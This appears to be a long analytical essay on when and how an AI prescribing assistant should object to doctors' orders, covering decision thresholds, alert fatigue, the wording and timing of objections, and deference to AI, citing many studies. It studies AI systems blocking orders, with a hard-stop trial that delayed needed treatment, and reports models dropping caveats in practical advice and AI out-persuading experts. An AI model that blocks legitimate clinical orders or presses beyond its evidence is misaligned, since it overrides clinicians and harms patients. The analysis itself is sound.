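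The threshold should also depend on the stakes. For a possible tenfold overdose, B might be 1,000, and the threshold for a doctor who always yields drops to about 2%. For a trivial error with a B of 10, it rises to 70%. This is a reason to grade objections, as an assistant in Nairobi clinics does with red, yellow and green thresholds. But people may yield more readily to a frightening warning, as students in Skitka's study did when a reactor might be overheating. If so, b rises with B, and the threshold for grave warnings should not fall as far.

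### Related models

Researchers studying AI advice have reached similar conclusions with more complex models. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) finds that an AI should advise on every case if the person always recognises good advice and loses nothing by considering it. The rule above gives the same result, since the threshold is zero when b and k are both zero. When people judge advice imperfectly and spend effort on it, advising on every case does harm.

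*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds that people differ in which advice they reject, partly because some are more confident than others and some have better grounds for their confidence. A hospital that used the same values of a and b for all its doctors would therefore set the wrong threshold for many of them.

*PRISM* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI agents that offer help without being asked. The agent estimates the chance that the user needs help and the chance that the user will accept it. It speaks only if the chance of acceptance is above a threshold, which rises as the chance of need falls. This makes sense for offers of help, because people tend to accept help that they want. But the test uses a single chance of acceptance, whereas the rule above uses both a and b. Such an agent would therefore speak more readily to someone who accepts everything, although an assistant should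 need stronger grounds to object to that person's instructions.

PRISM also uses its slower, more careful reasoning only for cases near the threshold. Similarly, if the ibuprofen prescription falls just short of the threshold, a prescribing assistant could look up the patient's latest kidney test before deciding whether to object. *Code Review is a Conversation*, a 2026 paper on AI assistants that review software, lists options between objecting and staying silent, such as asking a question or requesting evidence. In the ibuprofen case, the assistant could ask whether the patient still takes furosemide. The answer might resolve whether to object, and a question gives a deferential doctor less reason to drop the prescription than an objection would.

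The burden on the person's attention, k, also changes from moment to moment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits Eric Horvitz with the idea of timing alerts by weighing how critical the message is and how much delay would matter against how disruptive the interruption would be. An objection to a routine prescription may be worth making when the doctor is reviewing her orders but not while she is resuscitating someone.

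### How one objection affects the next

The rule treats each objection in isolation, but a doctor who has just dismissed several bad objections may pay less attention to the next good one. *When not to help* (2025) argues that users who get too much advice may disengage and later ignore good advice they need. Its proposed assistant keeps an estimate of how engaged the user is and plans its advice accordingly. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also models the chance that a person follows advice, and lets the machine withhold advice until a critical moment.

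Even a small loss of attention can matter. If each wrong objection makes a doctor who weighs objections well 0.1 percentage points less likely to yield to each of the next 45 right ones, the expected loss is 45 × 0.001 × 100, or 4.5 points. That is more than the 2 points that a wrong objection loses on average by making her drop a sound instruction. Including this loss raises her threshold from 3.3% to about 7.8%.

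Some evidence suggests that frequent advice makes people less responsive to it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment on risk predictions in which participants who received more frequent advice followed it less often, with a correlation of −0.23. But the selective systems in the experiment also chose which advice to give, so participants who received less advice may have followed it more often because it was more useful.

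Holding back could also have drawbacks. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that withholding poor advice helps only if people stay receptive to the advice they still get, and that researchers have barely studied whether they do.

### When silence looks like approval

People respond to an alarm's silence as well as to its sound. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for relaxing when there is none. "Reliance" has a narrower meaning here than it does in "overreliance".

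Compliance should depend on how often the assistant's objections are right, and reliance on how often the instructions it lets pass are sound. These rates can be very different. In the example with a base rate of 5%, about half of the assistant's objections are right, but 99.4% of the instructions it lets pass are sound, so a sensible doctor would check each objection carefully and worry much less about the rest.

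Skitka's students took their aid's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, and frequent objections may strengthen that impression. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes research in which operators trusted a system that gave many false alarms not to miss anything, but did not automatically act on its alarms. When a system missed many problems, they distrusted its silence and believed its alarms. Both responses are reasonable, because a system that sounds an alarm on weak evidence will usually miss fewer problems.

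A more controlled experiment complicates this. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image in the aided rounds, a red cue warned that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. In two of the four groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cues relied on the green ones, while those with the less accurate red cues showed no sign of using the green ones, even though these were just as accurate as the first group's.

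Too many wrong objections may therefore lead people to distrust an assistant's silence as well as its objections. But the students learned after every image whether they had been right, while a doctor may never learn that the assistant missed something. The students also saw an explicit all-clear rather than no message at all. People are probably most likely to take silence as approval when an assistant objects often and is usually right.

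Treating the assistant's silence as approval can reduce the total number of mistakes but leave some kinds unchecked. Suppose a doctor working alone would catch 30 of her 50 mistakes by checking every prescription again. If she stops doing this and acts on the assistant's objections, only 5 mistakes get through instead of 20. But all 5 might involve medicines that patients buy without a prescription, which the assistant never sees. She then can't learn anything about those medicines from its silence, and if she used to ask patients about them when she rechecked prescriptions, she has given up the only check that could have caught these mistakes.

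The assistant may also stay silent when it suspects a mistake. With a threshold of 17.5%, it will say nothing about a prescription that has a 15% chance of being a mistake, three times the usual risk. A doctor who always yields would get the least warning about such cases, and is also the most likely to read silence as approval.

The assistant can reduce this problem by stating what it did not check. For the ibuprofen, it might write: "I checked the listed drugs. I found no kidney test from the past year." The doctor then knows that she still needs to check the patient's kidneys. If every prescription came with such a note, she would probably stop reading them, much as Skitka's students gained nothing from a "Verify" prompt that accompanied every instruction. The assistant should mention a missing kidney test when the doctor prescribes ibuprofen, but not when she prescribes a moisturiser.

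It is unknown whether clinicians would act on such notes. The nearest evidence comes from language models that check computer code for security flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave these models notes from an analysis program, and some of the notes were false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

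People may not behave like these models, but an AI assistant often relies on other software, such as a drug database, and could make the same mistake. Liu and Gao had one model check each note separately, then showed it which claims had failed. Its accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. An assistant could similarly check that a database's "no interaction found" covers every drug on the patient's list before staying silent.

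### When doctors override most alerts

Hospital prescribing systems have long warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the pooled override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%.

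The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, so that doctors also miss those that could prevent harm. A doctor who dismisses 80% of alerts regardless of whether they are right also has a high threshold in the earlier table, because she adds no more judgment than one who accepts them all.

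Doctors can have a high override rate without making this mistake. If only 1% of prescriptions are mistaken, the assistant in the first table is right in 15% of its objections, and a doctor with perfect judgment would override the other 85%. To judge the doctors, we need to know how many of their overrides were wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues report shares of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

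An override can also mean that the doctor took the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92.2%. But for 33% of the overrides the doctors gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", and for another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they all did as they said, doctors acted on about 63% of the alerts, rather than the 8% that the override rate implies. Some may have clicked the most convenient reason.

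Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They argue that if fatigue were causing doctors to override alerts, doctors should override all types at similar rates. In one study they discuss, the rates varied considerably by type, and doctors were most often wrong to override alerts about drug interactions. The doctors may have underestimated the importance of those alerts. In that case, showing fewer of them would not correct the misjudgment and might remove some warnings that patients needed.

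One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in doctors' rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline. This would distinguish doctors who have tired of the alerts from those who never found them useful.

Doctors accept most alerts of some kinds. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about ibuprofen-like drugs for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. The yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no lasting decline, although doctors became more likely to override them as the alerts accumulated. These figures do not show which responses were appropriate.

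Doctors were also less likely to accept an alert when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before. They accepted 40% of these alerts, and the remaining figures imply that they accepted about 96% of the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again, and an assistant could check whether the patient had done so before objecting. Dropping objections that the patient's history answers would raise the share that are right, whereas hard-stop alerts, which block an order, make doctors more likely to yield to any objection, right or wrong.

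## Wording and timing the objection

An assistant with good grounds to object still has to choose how and when to do it. It can offer its own plan or criticise the doctor's, speak before or after she decides, give reasons or only a conclusion, and let her carry on or block the order. In the rule for objecting, *a* is the chance that she yields to a right objection and *b* is the chance that she yields to a wrong one. A good choice raises *a* more than *b*.

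### Proposing a plan or criticising one

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Every pilot could sketch routes on a map, point by point, while the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

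On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose that one, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who were shown the suggestion automatically.

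Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that four times as many pilots accepted a poor change of route with one design as with another. Each group had ten pilots, so the difference was four pilots against one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

A flight out of Portland, where several routes were reasonable, gives better evidence that suggestions steer people. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion flew the computer's route. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose it, and most of the ten stayed further from the storm.

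The computer's suggestions also helped pilots choose routes. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. The computer proposed the northern route, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions went north.

The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio were still thinking about the problem. Nine of the ten who were shown it automatically also worked out a different kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them considered going west, rejected that route only because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end, and went back to the computer's. They did not ask what would happen if the storm forecast was wrong.

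Sketching tended to raise that question, because a pilot picking the next point on the route must look closely at the storm beside it. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) adds results from 27 airline dispatchers and concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options.

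People do not always accept a program's suggestions. According to Aerospace America, Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning program during a six-month trial that began in 2020. That figure does not show how many of the rejected suggestions were good.

The alternative is a critiquing system, which waits for the person's plan and comments on it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested one with blood-bank technologists in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). These technologists work out which antibodies in a patient's blood would attack donated red cells, ruling out candidates one at a time from a panel of test results. The program commented when a technologist ruled out an antibody wrongly or skipped a step. Technologists who received these comments made fewer mistakes than those who used the same software with the comments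 turned off.

The technologists had already studied the test results when a comment appeared, and they could recheck the result in question. This made a wrong comment easier to reject than a wrong answer shown at the start. But the task also suited criticism unusually well, because it consists of small steps that a person can check separately.

Critiquing is also appealing when time is short because the program interrupts only if it finds a problem with the plan. *Critiquing* (1996) describes TraumaTIQ, which comments on a trauma physician's intended treatment before the physician carries it out. Its assessments of plans predicted how human judges rated the same cases, but this result does not show how the program affects physicians.

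Because a critique starts from the person's plan, it may leave a better alternative unmentioned. For the pilots heading south from Oakland, a useful critique would have been "Your route has a headwind. Have you compared the winds to the north?" It supplies the fact that three of them had missed and points to the alternative without choosing it for them. Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of the storm and letting the pilot compare them, but they warn that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

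### Speaking before or after the person commits

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested timing directly with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

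One group recorded an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The other saw the advice first, answered, and then could reconsider. Both groups received 12 recommendations, six good and six misleading. The results cover 148 trainees.

| Advice | Outcome | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Chose the right plan and reason | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading | Copied the advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
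| Good | Chose the right plan and reason | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging the case before seeing the AI's advice substantially protected trainees against bad advice. Even when the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI. Those who saw misleading advice first did worse than the group without AI.

The trainees who judged first were still open to good advice, even though people who have committed to an answer might be expected to defend it. When the advice was good, 19.5% of their answers changed from wrong to right, and when it was misleading, 10.3% changed from right to wrong. Their final accuracy with good advice was only one percentage point lower than the other group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trial was too small to rule out a larger loss, perhaps around 10 points.

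If the assistant is usually right, it matters a great deal how much good advice is lost. Suppose judging first raises accuracy by 16 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the advice is right. Judging first then improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If the drop is 10 points instead of 1, more than 38% of the advice would have to be wrong. A rule that helps people with a mediocre assistant could therefore make them less accurate with an excellent one.

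The diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI was usually right, offers weak evidence of such a drawback. Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did slightly worse than those who saw it first, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two workflows also differed in other ways.

Yan's experiment does not show how much time judging first adds. The trainees who saw the advice first took somewhat longer, but they also had to answer twice. In ordinary work, people could read the advice and decide once, which would be quicker.

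Asking people to decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a task about the nutritional content of meals. People either decided before seeing the AI's advice, waited for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who generally enjoy demanding thought. Doctors in a busy clinic might therefore dislike such a step and look for ways around it.

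An objection provides some of this protection because the assistant responds after the doctor has given an instruction, so she can compare its reasons with her own. But this works only if she thought about the instruction before giving it. If she learns that the assistant catches most of her slips, she may start entering rough orders out of habit and waiting for corrections, and her orders would then no longer reflect her independent judgment.

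The assistant needs to be independent too, since the model in Everett's trial leaned towards diagnoses that clinicians had already given it. A prescribing assistant could analyse the patient's record before the doctor enters her order, withhold the result until she does, and then compare the two. It should raise any objection before the patient leaves the room, while the doctor can still ask the patient questions.

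### Giving reasons

Many designers have hoped that explanations would help people recognise when an AI is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), using an image-reading AI of a kind that predates today's assistants. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI's predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas of the chest X-ray and should have revealed that the biased models were using irrelevant features.

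Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The apparent benefit of explanations, about 2 points, was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

Written reasons from a language model can do more harm than a highlighted image because they are fluent and seem to make a case. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, though citations may affect physicians differently from the general public. In the rule for objecting, an explanation alone raised both a and b, while a source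 or a visible contradiction helped keep b down.

Liu and Gao, summarizing earlier research on people, report that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues demonstrated this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI marks its path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking easy compared with solving the maze. A larger reward for being right also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible reward.

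The highlighted X-rays offered no such shortcut, because a clinician has to read the X-ray to tell whether a bright patch in the lower lung is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia, and reading it is the task the AI was supposed to help with. In the ibuprofen case, the doctor would need some pharmacology to work out the danger herself, but she could ask in a moment whether the patient still takes furosemide.

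Even an easily checked reason can mislead if it isn't enough to justify the objection. If the assistant objects to ibuprofen by pointing out that the patient is 78, the doctor can quickly confirm the age and may feel that she has verified the objection, although many 78-year-olds take ibuprofen safely. The assistant should name a fact that would change its conclusion if it were false.

### Stating uncertainty

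An assistant can also say how sure it is. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), where 404 people, most of them helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

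These were members of the public, and a doctor might respond differently. Expressions of doubt also help only if they appear more often when the assistant is wrong, because a doctor can't tell which objections to examine if the assistant hedges all of them.

Current models may omit their doubts when people ask for practical advice, which is when people most need to hear them. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models expressed appropriate caution in 91.7% to 100% of responses when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationship raised the rates to between 71.4% and 100%.

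A doctor's instruction is a practical request, so an assistant might similarly leave out doubts that it would express in a seminar. A hospital could add a second step that checks each objection for missing caveats before the doctor sees it. But causal claims were unjustified in all of Okumura's scenarios, so a model that hedged every claim would have scored perfectly. A test of the second step should therefore also include objections with strong evidence, to see whether it adds unwarranted doubt.

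### Blocking the order

The most forceful objection stops the doctor from going ahead. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert that was very hard to override, in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). The alert was meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either the alert or a control group.

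They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The response was desirable after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. None of the wording changes described above had nearly as large an effect. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

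If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped roughly 85 additional orders, and at least four of these stops caused a clinically important delay. Whether the benefit outweighed this harm depends on how many of the other patients would have bled, which the trial could not establish. Its main measure also counted every dropped order as a success, including any the patient needed.

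A near-hard stop makes an alert difficult to override but doesn't help the doctor judge it, so it suits orders that are almost never justified, such as a tenfold overdose. Prescribing warfarin with this antibiotic is usually unwise but sometimes necessary, and the doctor is more likely than the software to identify those cases.

### One objection in three versions

The assistant could object to the ibuprofen prescription in several ways. The first version below follows the graded assertiveness that crew resource management teaches junior staff.

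- A graded challenge. The assistant begins, "Have you seen that she takes ramipril and furosemide?" If the doctor carries on, it adds, "Ibuprofen with those two drugs can injure her kidneys." Next comes "Doctor, this prescription is unsafe. Cancel it now." Finally, it holds the order.
- A bare verdict. "Ibuprofen is not recommended for this patient. Risk: high."
- A critique that names a fact to check. "Her record lists ramipril and furosemide, and adding ibuprofen to both can injure the kidneys. Is she still taking furosemide? If not, the risk is lower, but I would still want a kidney test, and I can find none from the past year."

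A verdict without reasons is quick to read, but the doctor can do little except follow or ignore it. Her response will depend on how much she trusts the assistant in general, so she is likely to treat its right and wrong objections the same way.

With the critique, she can use what she knows by telling the assistant that the patient has stopped furosemide, and it can then reconsider. She also learns about the missing test, which matters whichever drug she chooses. The evidence for this wording comes from experiments with other tasks, so a hospital should test it by giving doctors correct and incorrect objections in each of the three forms.

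The graded challenge starts well, because its first two steps contain most of the same information and the opening question may be all an attentive doctor needs. The third step is a problem because it adds pressure without adding evidence. Unlike a captain hearing a first officer's challenge, a doctor who knows less pharmacology than the assistant may take a firmer tone as a sign of stronger evidence, when the assistant has only followed its script.

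Some invented numbers show how a firmer objection can leave patients worse off than a polite one. Suppose a polite objection persuades the doctor 60% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, while a firm one persuades her 90% and 40% of the time. As before, stopping a mistake is worth 100, dropping a sound instruction loses 20, and the chance that this prescription is a mistake is 10%. Leaving aside the doctor's attention, which both objections use equally, the polite objection is worth 6 − 1.8, or 4.2. The firm one catches more mistakes but is worth only 9 − 7.2, or 1.8, because it also persuades her to drop more sound prescriptions.

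In this example, a firmer objection raises a and b by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 16.7%, the same threshold as for a veto.

The firm objection becomes the better choice when the danger is grave enough. If stopping the mistake were worth 1,000, as with a possible tenfold overdose, the polite objection would be worth 58.2 and the firm one 82.8. An assistant should therefore object more firmly when the stakes are higher or it has found more evidence, such as a recent test showing that the patient's kidneys are already failing. If the doctor doesn't respond, that is a reason to make sure she has seen the message, but it doesn't make the objection more likely to be right.

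Some objections give the doctor no fact to check, such as one based on a faint pattern across thousands of records. Listing plausible reasons would then make the advice more persuasive without helping the doctor judge it. The assistant would do better to write, "This comes from a statistical pattern that you cannot confirm from her chart," and to add how often similar warnings have proved right.

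## Weighing an objection one cannot fully check, and deciding who has the last word

A doctor who cannot confirm an objection from the patient's chart can still ask how likely it is to be right, given that she and the assistant disagree. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug is safe for this patient, the answer depends on how accurate each of them usually is. Let a be the assistant's accuracy and h the doctor's. (In the rule for objecting, a meant the chance that she yields to a right objection.) If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, then:

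chance that the assistant is right when they disagree = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%. Over 1,000 prescriptions, both are right in about 630 cases and both are wrong in about 30. Only the assistant is right in about 270, and only the doctor in about 70. They therefore disagree in about 340 cases, and the assistant is right in about 79% of those.

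The assistant is right 90% of the time on average, but the doctor should trust it less than that when they disagree, because disagreement from someone who is usually right is some evidence of a mistake. If she were also right 90% of the time, they would be equally likely to be right in a dispute. If she were only guessing, the assistant would still have a 90% chance of being right.

### Shared errors, private facts and disputed aims

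Errors are rarely independent in practice. A doctor and an assistant may both miss a clue that nobody wrote in the chart. Suppose the assistant is still right on 90% of 1,000 prescriptions and the doctor on 70%, but both are wrong on 80 instead of 30. When they disagree, the assistant is right 220 times and the doctor 20 times, so the assistant is right in 92% of disagreements. Shared errors strengthen the case for the more accurate party in a dispute, but they make agreement less reassuring, because the share of agreed answers that are right falls from 95% to 89%.

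In a Copenhagen trial, software listened to emergency calls and warned dispatchers of possible cardiac arrests. The software and the dispatchers seem to have shared errors, since they missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer, as Hildt (2025) reports in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. They seem to have neglected the alerts, which gave no reasons and which they had no way to check. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests a lack of trust and training. The software also raised many false alarms. The trial is evidence that people do not always follow warnings they cannot check.

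The formula also leaves out facts that only one side has. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds and that a weather forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He trusts her judgment completely, but instead of adopting her 5%, he should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser an "expert" if you simply adopt her probabilities, and a "guru" if you adopt them after taking into account your own information.

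The doctor in the ibuprofen example can treat the assistant as a guru by telling it that the patient has stopped furosemide and asking again. She should leave out her own conclusion so that it does not bias the assistant's answer.

Sometimes the doctor cannot put what she knows into words. Suppose the patient looks well in a way she would expect to see five times as often when a prescription is sound as when it is mistaken. The odds that the assistant is right then drop from 270 to 70 to 270 to 350, or about 44%. A single observation like this can make the assistant more likely to be wrong than right, provided the assistant has not already taken it into account.

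The calculation does not apply if the doctor and the assistant disagree about aims, such as whether the wedding is worth some risk to the patient's kidneys, because the assistant's 90% accuracy is only for questions that have a right answer.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a good adviser. If the forecaster announced it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad. The intensive-care doctors who stopped wildly excessive doses reasoned similarly. But he also argues that people can't reasonably conclude they are the better judge just by noting their disagreements with an adviser and assuming the adviser made most of the mistakes. A doctor does this if she counts every objection she has rejected as a false alarm. After fifty rejections, she will seem to have a long record of the assistant's errors, although nobody has checked whether the objections were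 wrong.

### How someone who knows less can judge an expert

The doctor still needs some idea of how accurate the assistant is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, what others say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

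Novices have trouble using experts' arguments because they often cannot judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from a debate if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. He also says that quick, smooth replies may suggest mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A language model's fluency is almost worthless as a sign of mastery, since the model writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

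A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the two experts are at least partly independent. Suppose a second assistant, also right 90% of the time, raises the same objection to the ibuprofen. If its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that the objection is right rises from 79% to 97%. If it always copies the first, the chance stays at 79%. Goldman proves the general point using the example of a guru and his blind followers, whose agreement adds nothing because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose the guru carefully might, for instance, provide some evidence that the guru is reliable. But two copies of the same model did not choose each other, so a hospital should not count them as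 two opinions.

An adviser's interests also affect how far its advice can be trusted. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A hospital should therefore ask who built its assistant and whether they gain when doctors prescribe one drug over another.

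Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can judge an expert by waiting for claims like this to become easy to check. An objection that ibuprofen will injure a patient's kidneys becomes easier to check after a blood test the following week.

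But this test is available only if the doctor overrules the objection. If she cancels the prescription, nobody finds out what the drug would have done. A doctor who always yields therefore gets no evidence about whether the objections were right, however long she works with the assistant. The hospital would have to get that evidence another way, for example by asking pharmacists to review a sample of cancelled prescriptions.

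### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do after identifying a better-informed source. Linda Zagzebski, adapting an idea of Joseph Raz's, argues that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, a position called preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out how the argument would apply to AI. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your opinion with its answer will tend to make the result less accurate.

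The prescriptions show when this is true. A doctor who always adopted the assistant's answer would be right 900 times in 1,000. If she instead overruled it in 100 of their 340 disagreements, with no ability to tell which ones she had right, she would lose about 79 right answers and gain about 21, lowering her score to about 841. Overruling helps only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it, and the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggest that people often fall short of this.

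Preemptionism about AI holds that the AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this view because an AI's record of success may lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons may also get only an unexplained verdict in their place. Lange prefers the total evidence view, which treats the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. He thinks people should defer to the AI unless the question lies outside the field in which it has been validated, it has shown bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has evidence that it plausibly did not consider.

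In practice this is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions. The last exception covers Elga's cloud-seeding example and the patient who stopped taking furosemide. It is easy to abuse, since almost anyone can think of something an AI might have overlooked. The doctor can guard against that by telling the assistant what it might have overlooked and seeing whether its answer changes.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI can ever be an authority on what to believe. Lange thinks that some systems qualify because they are more reliable than their users. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that no AI system can have genuine expertise. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. The disagreement is largely about whether expertise requires more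 than being right. The doctor can estimate how likely an objection is to be correct without settling this, because the estimate depends on the assistant's accuracy, as it would with a thermometer. The dispute matters more if she wants to know whether the assistant can take responsibility for its advice or understand why the patient wants to stand at a wedding.

### Persuasive and wrong

All of this assumes that the doctor can estimate the assistant's accuracy separately from how convincing it sounds, which may be difficult. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. The team came largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or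 an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

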